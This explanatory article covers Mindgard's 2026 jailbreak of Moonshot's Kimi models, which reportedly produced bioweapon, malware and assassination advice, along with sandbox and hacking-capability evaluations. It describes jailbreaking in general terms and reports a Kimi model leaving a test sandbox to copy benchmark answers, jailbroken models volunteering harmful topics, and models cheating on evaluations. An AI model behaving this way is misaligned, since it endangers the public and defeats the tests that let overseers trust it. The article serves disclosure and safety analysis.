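# The 2026 jailbreak of Moonshot's Kimi models

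## What are Kimi, Mindgard and a jailbreak?

In July 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, bypassed the safeguards meant to stop two Chinese AI models from giving harmful answers, and got them to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Both models, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 Swarm, come from Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing. Mindgard published its findings on its blog on 12 September, and the BBC brought the case to a wide public at the end of that month. Other outlets then published accounts that drew on the BBC's. One of these, bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), reported that Moonshot was conducting an internal review.

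### Moonshot AI and the Kimi models

Moonshot develops the Kimi family of large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write text and code. The public can use them through Moonshot's Kimi assistant. The models in this case descend from Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025. As Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, K2 had one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Moonshot released K2.6, which is the same size, on 20 April 2026. In *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI stresses the model's ability to do long coding jobs and to work with little supervision.

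K3 is much larger. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, only 104 billion of which are used for any one piece of text, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. In the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company called it the first open model of its class but conceded that it still trailed two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Mindgard dates its findings to July, so its work on K3 must fall within about two weeks of the model's release. Moonshot introduced a successor, K3.1 Pro, in October, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

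K2.6 and K3 are both open-weight models, which means anyone can download, run and alter their weights, or trained parameters. Moonshot also offers a hosted service, where the model stays on the company's own computers and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. K3 was available on the hosted service from launch day, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirmed that the company met that date. K3 is released under Moonshot's own licence. As TechInformed summarised it, people may use, modify and distribute K3, but certain businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement. In practice, Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on, and few individuals own even one of that kind.

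"K3 Swarm" is a way of running Kimi K3, not a separate model. Moonshot AI's help page, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, describes Agent Swarm as a feature "currently powered by Kimi K3 (K3 Swarm)". An earlier version of the page was titled *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, so the label changes with the underlying model.

An agent here is a model that uses tools, such as web search or a way to run code, to work through a task in many steps. In a swarm, a main agent divides the task among up to 300 subagents working at the same time, then combines their results. For Swarm, Moonshot took the underlying model and gave the main agent some extra training in how to delegate. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its work turns out well, and left the subagents unchanged during this training.

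Press accounts correctly count two models, K2.6 and K3, but Mindgard's finding about K3 concerns Swarm, a product in which one agent directs many others. Either the main agent or the subagents could fail to refuse a request, and a result from Swarm may not hold for K3 in an ordinary chat. Moonshot sells Swarm to paying members on its own service, so Mindgard presumably tested K3 there, with whatever protections Moonshot had running, rather than on a downloaded copy with those protections removed.

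### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards can sit inside a model or around it, and a company running a hosted service can also watch its customers.

The safeguard inside the model is refusal training. After a model has learned from its main body of text, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. This training changes the weights, so every copy of them includes the safeguard.

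Filters are separate programs that check what the user sends or what the model writes, and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic uses them to stop advanced hacking queries, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. A developer can switch filters off without changing the model, and evaluators sometimes need that done. In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, compared Kimi K3 with American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran the American models with "system-level safeguards disabled" to see the most those models could do, although the versions on sale have them enabled. Moonshot reports in the notes to K3's model card that ten of the 80 coding tasks in an in-house set triggered another developer's filter, which it calls the "cyber guard" of GPT-5.6 Sol.

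Moonshot's own service seems to have a filter too. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service, where a provider filter was active, with the official weights running on another company's computers without such a filter. The comparison illustrates that a provider's filter is not included in the model's weights. The audit was small, and the two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so it cannot isolate the filter's effect.

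A company that runs a hosted service can monitor what a customer asks over days or weeks, notice a pattern that no single question reveals, and ban the customer. bdnews24.com noted in its account of the Kimi case that Anthropic had recently reported identifying and disrupting attempts to use one of its models to support biological weapons development. Nobody can monitor users this way when they run a model on their own machines. According to AsiaOne, a developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards after an open release.

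Moonshot's published material gives little indication of how much of this it had in place in July. Neither the launch post nor the model card for K3 describes any safety testing, and none of the three limitations listed in the launch post concerns harmful requests. However, Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" to such requests in internal tests.

### Refusing and forgetting

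A model learns about chemistry, biology and computer security in the long first stage of training, from textbooks, papers, forums and other material. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It makes the model likely to refuse requests that resemble those in the training examples, but it leaves most of the knowledge needed to answer them in place, spread over the same parameters that the model uses for harmless questions about the same subjects.

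K3.1 Pro gives a clear demonstration. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found that the model almost always refused direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and that with a jailbreak it gave harmful help on nearly all of them. Refusal training could not have deleted much if a change in the input was enough to bring the help back. (Whether such help is any good is another matter. A model can be perfectly willing and wrong.)

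According to AsiaOne, Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking knowledge by removing cyber-related data from its training text and from the simulated environments in which it practised, while keeping its general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the removal. Its score was about a tenth lower but still higher than its predecessor's. Much of the ability probably survived because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills.

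A jailbreak is input written to make a model give answers that its developer trained or set it to refuse. A model trained to refuse recognisable kinds of request can still hold the information needed to answer them, so the attacker looks for input that gets the information without triggering a refusal. Mindgard used complex instructions, according to bdnews24.com. The attacker doesn't break into a computer or change the model, so the refusals are still in place when the next user opens a conversation. Someone who has the model's weights can instead retrain it until it stops refusing, and then needs no jailbreak.

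A jailbreak is only needed where a model would otherwise refuse. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or from offensive hacking during their tests. Mindgard's finding matters because it concerns subjects on which Moonshot intended its models to refuse.

### An agent that breaks rules by itself

K3 was also in the news that summer over a separate safety incident, which is easy to confuse with the jailbreak. In August, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Frontier Security, an American research organization, had found that K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what code run by a model can reach. In *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Ticong (2026) described a dispute over whether to blame the model's guardrails or the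 testers' configuration of the sandbox.

That incident was not a jailbreak, whichever account of it is correct. In a jailbreak, a person deliberately tries to get something forbidden from the model, and the model's fault is that it complies. An agent that leaves its sandbox during a task may be doing something no user asked for. Moonshot had warned of a milder form of this under the heading "Excessive proactiveness", saying that K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when a task runs into difficulty or the user's wishes are unclear. It advised writing stricter limits into the model's standing instructions. This is sensible advice for customers who want the agent to stay within those limits, but it offers no protection against a customer who is trying to make the agent break them.

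Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told the BBC that a jailbroken Kimi went on to offer recommendations on other harmful topics without being asked. This behavior still belongs with the jailbreak because it came after a person had deliberately got the model past its safeguards.

### Mindgard

Red-teaming means attacking a system with good intent, to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer and a criminal may type the same words into the same model, but they use the answer differently. Mindgard is paid to red-team AI systems and also sells software that automates part of the work.

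Mindgard's *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents* dates the company's founding to 2022 and traces it to Garraghan's research at Lancaster University in north-west England. Lancaster University's *Mindgard Spinout* also credits a co-founder, Neeraj Suri. Garraghan is now the company's chief science officer, under chief executive James Brear, and remains a professor at Lancaster and research director of its AI security laboratory. Wullman (2026), in *A dangerous security breach*, a Hebrew report for the Israeli site ynet, describes Mindgard's researchers as working from the university, which makes the firm sound more academic than it is. According to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*, Mindgard has bases in London and Boston and customers in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming, semiconductors and healthcare. The company published the Kimi findings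 on its own blog, and they should not be treated as having the university's authority.

Mindgard also has a financial interest in AI security being a serious problem. On 12 August 2026, about two weeks after it first wrote to Moonshot and a month before it published its finding, it announced a $30 million investment round. The announcement, Mindgard (2026), promotes the company's technology by citing flaws it had found in the coding tool Cursor, Google's Antigravity, and ChatGPT's image generation. It does not mention Kimi, so nothing connects the Kimi finding with the fundraising. But Mindgard has a general incentive to publicise such failures, because it sells protection against them. Mindgard's *Disclosures* also states that what the company learns from such findings goes into its commercial platform.

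Mindgard's commercial interest does not make its findings false. Such interests are normal in computer security, where much of the public knowledge about flaws comes from firms that sell defences. Moonshot has a product to protect, but by Wullman's account it did not reject the findings. Others have also checked Mindgard's record to some extent. By its own count, Mindgard has reported 156 vulnerabilities to 24 companies, which confirmed 132 and fixed 98.

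That record lends more support to some parts of the Kimi case than to others. Of the three flaws Mindgard names in its funding announcement, the two in Cursor and Antigravity are software faults, which the maker can reproduce and confirm. Moonshot can check a claim that its model dropped its refusals in the same way, provided it has the inputs. But biologists would have to judge whether the advice that followed would have worked, and a good record in software security doesn't help much with that.

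## What did the researchers get the models to say?

By Mindgard's account, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm gave harmful help in six areas once the researchers had jailbroken them. Song (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi Gives Out Bioweapon and Assassination Methods After Jailbreak*, a Korean report for the news site Wikitree, takes the list from Mindgard's blog post: biological weapons, malware, explosives, terrorism, targeted violence and assassination planning. Mindgard described the output as detailed and actionable, meaning that a person could act on it. Other outlets give a shorter list. The headline of Fox News' *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* (2026) mentions only biological weapons and assassinations, and so does the account by bdnews24.com. (Fox News also spells Garraghan's name "Garrigan". It is the same man.)

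### The reported categories

A biological weapon uses an organism, such as a bacterium or virus, or a toxin that an organism produces, to cause illness or death. Neither bdnews24.com nor Song identifies the organism Kimi discussed or the part of the work it offered to help with. bdnews24.com writes of "advice", Fox News of "instructions", and Wullman describes the models as teaching researchers to make such weapons. "Advice" is the safest of these terms because it can be very general, whereas "instructions" suggests a sequence of steps, and neither bdnews24.com nor Song reports having seen the answers.

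The accounts disagree about whether the researchers or the models raised the subject of assassination. bdnews24.com lists assassination advice among the things the researchers manipulated the models into providing. Song, relying on the business site Startup Fortune, reports that both models went beyond the questions about biological weapons and brought up assassination methods unprompted. Garraghan's quoted remarks don't settle the question, because he mentioned other harmful topics without naming any.

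A single answer about killing a politician might count as terrorism, targeted violence and assassination planning, so the six labels don't necessarily represent six separate results. Malware, meaning harmful software that the model writes for someone to use elsewhere, is easier to distinguish from the other labels. It is separate from Mindgard's claim that an attacker could run code on Moonshot's own computers. Song lists explosives but gives no details.

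The reporting gives no good basis for saying that K2.6 or K3 Swarm gave guidance on sarin. Sarin is a manufactured nerve agent, which makes it a chemical weapon rather than a biological one. Mindgard's list, as Song gives it, has no entry for chemical weapons (explosives are a separate class), and bdnews24.com mentions no chemical agent. FAR.AI, a different group of researchers, did test a later Kimi model on requests about chemical attacks, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*.

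The accounts also don't identify which model produced which categories. bdnews24.com attributes the advice on biological weapons and assassinations to both models together, and Song attributes the longer list to Kimi without specifying a model. Both models may have produced everything on that list, or K2.6, which had been available for three months, may have produced most of the material and K3 Swarm a small part.

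### Offers that nobody asked for

Garraghan told the BBC that once the jailbreak had worked, Kimi would "freely offer up recommendations about other topics that are also nefarious". He called it "inventive and creative" in doing so.

When a model begins to propose forbidden subjects, the jailbreak has probably suppressed its refusals for the rest of the conversation, including on subjects the attacker never raised. A model that has only answered one forbidden question might still refuse the next, and the attacker would then have to find a way past that refusal too.

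Volunteered suggestions also reduce what the user has to know. People with bad intentions and little training often can't think of the right questions, which gives everyone else some protection. Futurism relays a New York Times report of a similar experience with another company's model. David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford University, was testing an unreleased chatbot for an AI company that the report does not name. The chatbot gave him instructions for engineering a deadly pathogen and using it in an attack. It was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to a quotation in AInauten's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, a summary of the Futurism article. Such suggestions would presumably help a beginner more than an expert, although a beginner would be much worse at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

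Tests that stop after one answer would miss a model that starts making suggestions five messages into a conversation. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at the American military academy at West Point, describes one such test, a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Its staff listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 sub-categories in a first run, and graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Each test consisted of one question and one answer, without a jailbreak or any follow-up, which makes it easier to compare many models.

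There are also innocent explanations for part of what Garraghan saw. Chatbots often end an answer by offering to help with something related, and a language model tends to produce text similar to what came before. After several pages about weapons, it is likely to make another suggestion about weapons, even without malice. K3 Swarm is also built to break a task into parts and pursue them, so some of its suggestions may be ordinary planning applied to a terrible task.

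Mindgard has kept the key part of its method private, so outsiders can't tell whether its input told the model to be forthcoming or to suggest further ideas. If it did, the model's suggestions would still count against the safeguards, but they would be weaker evidence that Kimi volunteers harmful ideas without being asked.

### How much is public about the tests

bdnews24.com, Wullman and Song all draw on the BBC, which relied on Mindgard for the findings. These reports therefore amount to one source for what the models wrote, and they leave out most of what a reader would need to judge it.

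Neither bdnews24.com nor Song gives the number of attempts on either model, or the share that succeeded. Mindgard could say it had bypassed Kimi's safeguards whether the jailbreak worked once in two hundred tries or every time, but a jailbreak that works every time would be a far more serious problem. If Mindgard's email to Moonshot on 27 July covered both models, the researchers had at most eleven days with K3 Swarm, the newer one. That is enough time for a large test if software sends the prompts, and Mindgard sells such software.

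Other tests have reported success rates. FAR.AI found that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4 per cent when jailbroken. Song, again relying on Startup Fortune, cites two more tests. In one, NBC News got OpenAI's o4-mini to give guidance related to biological weapons 93 per cent of the time. In the other, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing laboratory Z.ai, and simple jailbreaks got past its safety filters in between 64 and 100 per cent of attempts. These tests used different questions and different definitions of success, so their percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the models, but each gives some idea of how reliably the jailbreak worked. Without such a figure for K2.6 or K3 Swarm, nobody outside the two companies can say whether they were easier to jailbreak than their American competitors.

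K2.6 is an open-weight model, so anyone who has its weights and Mindgard's inputs could repeat the test on the same model. K3 Swarm runs on Moonshot's service, where the company can change the instructions, the filters or the underlying model without changing how the product looks to a customer. A researcher who repeated the K3 Swarm test in December, even with the original inputs, might be testing a different system under the same name.

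It is less clear how the researchers accessed K2.6, since they could have used Moonshot's service or a downloaded copy. The claim about Moonshot's computers suggests that they used the service for at least part of the work. If the harmful answers also came from the service, the jailbreak got past both the model's refusal training and any filter Moonshot was running. If they came from a downloaded copy, the result concerns refusal training alone. Agarwal, who compared two ways of accessing K3, also tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks. The audit applied the same protocol to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same period, so that readers could see whether a weakness was specific to Kimi. It came with logs, but it covered K3 rather than K3 Swarm and can't supply the details missing from Mindgard's account.

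The press accounts include no transcripts from either model. A transcript from K3 Swarm would be especially useful because it could show whether the main agent or a subagent wrote the harmful text, and whether one agent refused while the others continued.

Neither bdnews24.com nor Song mentions a biologist or anyone with weapons experience checking the answers. Such checks are possible, since Relman could judge the other company's chatbot because biosecurity is his field.

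### Did the model answer, was it right, and would it help?

Headlines about the case conflate three claims that need different evidence: that Kimi answered, that its answers were correct, and that they would have helped someone planning harm.

The claim that Kimi answered is well supported. Mindgard published it under its own name, and Moonshot, which could check the findings, did not reject them, according to Wullman. The company's statement that its models had a high refusal rate in internal tests does not contradict the claim, since a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken. FAR.AI's result makes the claim even more plausible, because Moonshot's next model failed in the same general way. However, nobody else has repeated Mindgard's own test. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment of K3 was about hacking, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Mindgard's findings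 about weapons.

A jailbroken model may answer a question it would normally refuse with only the general information found in any encyclopedia, or it may go into specifics. Mindgard described Kimi's output as detailed, which suggests it was closer to the second kind, but this is Mindgard's own assessment, and the accounts don't explain how the company graded the answers.

Song reports that, according to the BBC, no one has demonstrated that the answers work, and that Mindgard itself does not present the results as proof that anyone could make a weapon. Garraghan's remark about creativity is not evidence that the answers are correct. Language models sometimes invent facts and state them fluently, so a creative answer about biology may be wrong.

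Malware would be the easiest category to check for accuracy, because a tester can run it on an isolated machine and see what it does, and a security company has the staff to do this. A specialist would have to read an answer about biological weapons closely, and fully testing it in a laboratory would be dangerous and probably illegal. Assassination planning may have no single correct answer, so a checker might have to rely on the opinions of people who protect public figures for a living. If Mindgard published evidence of accuracy, malware would be the obvious place to start, but working malware would not show that the answers about biological weapons were accurate.

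Usefulness is even harder to establish, because it depends on who is asking and what other help that person has. It is known as uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the other help available. *Guardrails Under Test* says that "confident nonsense carries no uplift". That is right for an answer that is nonsense throughout, but an answer with a serious mistake in it could still point a capable reader towards the right literature. Accuracy doesn't guarantee uplift either, since an accurate answer might add nothing to what is in a textbook. A study of uplift would compare people who had Kimi's help with people who didn't, and the accounts of Mindgard's work include no such comparison.

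Mindgard's main argument, as Song reports it, is that the models should never have carried on a conversation about these subjects, whether or not their answers were accurate or provided uplift. It is therefore fair to say that Kimi discussed how to make biological weapons, but saying that it taught researchers to make them would go well beyond Mindgard's claim.

### Keeping the details back

Garraghan has defended the decision to publish partly by saying that Mindgard withheld the key part of its method. The case for withholding it is strong, because a working jailbreak is a piece of text that anyone can read and use the same day. Song repeats Startup Fortune's point that a company can fix a closed model with one update to its servers, whereas a published bypass would keep working on every copy of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

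Another concern is that printing the answers would give readers advice on weapons if the answers are accurate. Nobody has shown whether they are, so a responsible researcher has to allow for the possibility that they are.

But secrecy means that outsiders must rely on Mindgard's account. They can't repeat the test or check whether the answers were as detailed as Mindgard believes. They also can't find out whether the jailbreak works on other companies' models, which would suggest a problem across the industry rather than one specific to Moonshot.

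Researchers could avoid much of this problem by publishing the number of attempts, the dates, the route of access and the qualifications of whoever graded the answers. These details would be of little use to an attacker. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows one way to decide what to publish. Its author had planned to release some research code, but realised that a prompt in it could easily become a powerful jailbreak and decided to keep the jailbreak private. The post still reports that the test used 179 harmful requests, about weapons and hacking, on 23 models. Readers can't reproduce the result from these figures, but they can see that it didn't depend on a few lucky conversations.

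Relman declined to name the pathogen in question, but the public still learned that a biosecurity expert took the chatbot's instructions seriously. Mindgard could similarly show its transcripts in confidence to a few biologists, or to a government body such as UK AISI, and publish only their verdict on whether the advice was sound. Neither bdnews24.com nor Song reports that Mindgard has done this.

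## Could an attacker have used Kimi to run code on Moonshot's computers?

Mindgard also reported a security risk separate from the harmful answers. According to bdnews24.com, the firm believed that a compromised Kimi K2.6 could let hackers run code on "its computing infrastructure" and connect to the internet. "Its" is ambiguous, but Wullman names Moonshot's own computing resources. An attacker could probably have done at least part of this, because assistants like Kimi routinely run code for their customers. How serious the problem was depends on what that code could access, which the public accounts leave vague.

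The two reports differ on who would have been in danger. bdnews24.com describes a potential launchpad for cyber-attacks, so the victims would be elsewhere. Wullman writes that the weakness exposes the system itself to attack. The summary under the headline goes further and describes hackers taking over computing resources, but the body of the article supports only running code and connecting to the internet. Wullman also writes that "at least" K2.6 had the weakness, so it is unclear whether K3 Swarm had it too.

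Neither version describes an actual attack from Moonshot's machines. Mindgard claimed that hackers could launch one, and "compromised" presumably means that they would jailbreak the model first.

### Why a chatbot runs code

A language model produces text, and it can be bad at exact calculation. If a customer uploads a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows and asks for an average, the model may guess wrongly, so it writes a three-line program that will get the right answer. Software around the model runs the program in a separate computing environment and returns the output to the conversation. The model can then use the result or correct its program and try again.

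Many of Moonshot's products suit this way of working. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* links to several, including a website builder, a spreadsheet agent, a research agent and a coding tool. Penligent's *Kimi K3 Jailbreak Risk*, a post on a security vendor's blog, describes people using K3 to edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. It argues that in such settings, letting untrusted input influence a powerful action is a bigger worry than getting the model to produce prohibited text.

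Where the code runs depends on the product. A coding agent that a programmer installs usually runs commands on the programmer's own machine. A spreadsheet agent on a website normally uses a remote computer, which in Kimi's case would belong to Moonshot or a cloud company it rents from. Mindgard's claim is about these remote computers, so it doesn't apply to someone who downloads K2.6 and runs it at home.

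### What a sandbox should block

Any company that runs code for strangers has to assume that some of it is hostile. The usual defense is a sandbox, which should keep the code away from other customers' files, the company's passwords and internal network, and the rest of the machine it runs on. It should also limit how much computing power a session can use and delete everything in the session when it ends.

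Deciding how much internet access to allow is harder, because programmers often download packages of ready-made code and an agent building a website may need to look something up. An operator can block all outside connections, allow only a short list of approved destinations (an "allowlist"), or leave the connection open and watch for abuse.

A good sandbox works whether or not the model inside it has been jailbroken, because it limits what code can do regardless of what was said in the conversation. If a jailbreak alone is enough to let an attacker launch attacks through Kimi, Moonshot was relying on the model's refusals for protection that the sandbox should have provided.

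Suppose an attacker jailbreaks the model and has it run a password-cracking program inside the sandbox. The attacker has used the sandbox for something Moonshot didn't intend, but no barrier has failed. Moonshot loses some computing time, and it can restrict the loss with time limits and bans.

If the code can also reach the internet, it can contact other people's computers, and any attack on them will appear to come from Moonshot. Whether this is a security flaw depends on what Moonshot meant to allow, because some operators leave the connection open on purpose. UK AISI does so in some of its tests. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in one of these tests had used the internet access they were given to take sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

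Breaking out means getting past the sandbox into the machine underneath or Moonshot's internal systems. The attacker might then read other customers' conversations or steal the keys to other systems. A breakout would be an emergency for Moonshot, and it would require a flaw in the sandbox or a mistake in its setup.

Mindgard's claim, as bdnews24.com and Wullman report it, covers running code and reaching the internet, but not breaking out of the sandbox. The phrase about Moonshot's computing infrastructure does not necessarily describe a break-in, because a sandbox on Moonshot's computers is part of that infrastructure. Any customer whose spreadsheet Kimi analyses there is also running code on it.

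The jailbreak would matter if the model would otherwise refuse to write or run the attacker's program. It is less clear how much the attacker would gain, since anyone can rent a server for a few dollars. Moonshot's computers might offer free computing, an internet address that other companies have no reason to block, and an AI agent to do the work. But the attacker would be working through an account that Moonshot can inspect and close. The danger seems real but moderate, unless the sandbox also gave access to Moonshot's internal systems.

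### Has anyone confirmed or fixed it?

Press accounts from late September and early October include no public confirmation that an attacker could have used Kimi to run code on Moonshot's computers, and they report no fix. According to Wullman, Moonshot was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Moonshot chose not to reject them, but that was not an admission about the sandbox in particular. Wullman adds that Mindgard had not yet confirmed whether Moonshot's replies satisfied its researchers.

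This part should be much easier to settle than the advice on weapons. A tester can check for internet access by having the sandbox contact a server that the tester owns. Mindgard may have done this, but the word "believed" suggests that the researchers inferred some of the claim, perhaps because they stopped before doing anything that resembled an attack. Moonshot can also check its own network settings and logs.

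Moonshot could also fix the problem without retraining the model. If the sandbox had more internet access than the company intended, tightening the network rules would protect the hosted service for every customer at once. Outsiders might never notice the change, so the lack of a public announcement doesn't mean the weakness is still there. Until Moonshot or an independent tester says more, the claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

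### How capable is Kimi at hacking?

A sandbox used to launch attacks is more dangerous if the model operating it is good at hacking. The best public evidence of Kimi's hacking skill comes from the assessment by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They tested K3, so their scores can't be applied to K2.6, the model in Mindgard's claim. They also didn't examine Moonshot's sandbox.

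The institutes published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after K3's release, and updated them on 12 August. One of their two tests, ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It can progress through several stages, from crashing the program to controlling parts of its memory and finally to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

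K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, so its score reflects progress through the earlier stages of an attack. The best models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

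The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the rest by itself.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

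K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. An attack on a well-run company would be considerably harder, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its builders had deliberately left open.

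K3 attempted all this with its safeguards in place, whereas the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. The comparison is therefore a little misleading for anyone worried about ordinary criminals, who would face those safeguards in the versions on sale. Criminals may find K3 more useful than the stronger American models if those models refuse their requests.

The assessment was also preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests. They based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.

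A separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports the same conclusion. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 on three sets of tasks. K3 did well on short technical problems. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve any of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 solved nothing in the hardest set, which requires new research on real targets, and Irregular found that it still clearly trailed the strongest closed models.

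These results provide little evidence about whether K3 could break out of a sandbox on Moonshot's computers. K3 failed to finish an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine, so it might struggle against well-built isolation. However, a sandbox can also fail because someone misconfigured it, and finding such a mistake takes different skills. Irregular noted that K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. A human attacker could also bring code from elsewhere and use K3 only to run it, in which case its own ability would matter much less.

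The scores are also going out of date quickly. UK AISI later tested K3's successor, whose hacking ability Moonshot had deliberately reduced. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network.

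### The test in which K3 reached GitHub

In the Frontier Security incident in August, K3 reached the internet from a sandbox that wasn't Moonshot's. Frontier was testing K3 on defensive security tasks. According to Ticong, Frontier expected the test to have no outside access, but K3 reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It copied the benchmark's official files and searched them for the solutions.

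Frontier ran this test. The British government's AI Security Institute supplied only the software, an open-source framework called Inspect that anyone can use to build tests. Several news reports nevertheless made this sound like a break-in at a government laboratory. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described K3 finding its way out of a sandbox "from the British government's AI Security Institute".

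Frontier and UK AISI disagreed about who was at fault. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, said the company had found "a leak in the sandbox" and that Kimi's use of it suggested the model lacked internal guardrails. UK AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect, for which it publishes detailed guidance. Frontier replied that it had not intentionally enabled internet access.

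Frontier and the institute disagree less than the language makes it seem. Frontier says the network settings permitted connections to GitHub, and Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* traces the gap to a list of approved connections meant for maintaining software packages. Frontier clarified in its post that K3 did not exploit an unknown software flaw, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. "Escaped" is a strong word for using a connection that the settings allowed. Frontier could have left that connection open without meaning to, so its reply doesn't contradict the institute's point about responsibility.

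Singer's conclusion about K3's guardrails has weaker support. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) quotes him as saying that the lack of guardrails "makes this a very good hacking model". Copying answers from a public website takes little hacking skill, and the British and American scores are much better evidence of how well K3 can hack. These reports also don't make clear whether Frontier had told K3 to stay offline. If it hadn't, K3 defeated the purpose of the test but did not disobey an instruction.

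Other models take shortcuts too. UK AISI reported in July that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted any action that was prohibited or outside the task's scope as cheating.

The Next Web contrasts K3 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had also left their test environments that summer but went on to hack real companies. This difference is weaker evidence in K3's favour than it looks. Chivers (2026) observed in *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* that the answers K3 was looking for were freely available online, so it had no need to hack anyone. The test doesn't show what K3 would have done if the answers had been behind a password.

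The episode therefore doesn't confirm Mindgard's claim, which was about a different model on different computers. It is relevant to Moonshot in a more limited way, because a Kimi model used an open internet connection that the sandbox's operator didn't know about, and no attacker had told it to. Frontier advised testers to block network access by default, permit only the connections a task needs, and check the model's actions as well as its final answer. The same precautions would make a hosted assistant much less useful for launching attacks, even after a jailbreak.

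## When was Moonshot told, and was it right to publish?

Mindgard first emailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026 and published its findings 47 days later, on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked for comment that month. By the usual standards of computer security, 47 days is a reasonable wait when a company doesn't answer. But Mindgard seems to have made fewer attempts to reach Moonshot than its own rules call for.

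### From the first email to the internal review

Most of the dates below come from bdnews24.com. The exact day of the discovery comes from *Kimi aggirato con il jailbreaking, Moonshot apre una verifica sui modelli AI* (Bianchi, 2026), a short Italian report that gives no source for that date.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 on its hosted service |
| 20 July | Mindgard discovers the weaknesses |
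| 27 July | Mindgard emails Moonshot; Moonshot releases K3's weights |
| About 3 August | Mindgard sends a second message |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes its blog post |
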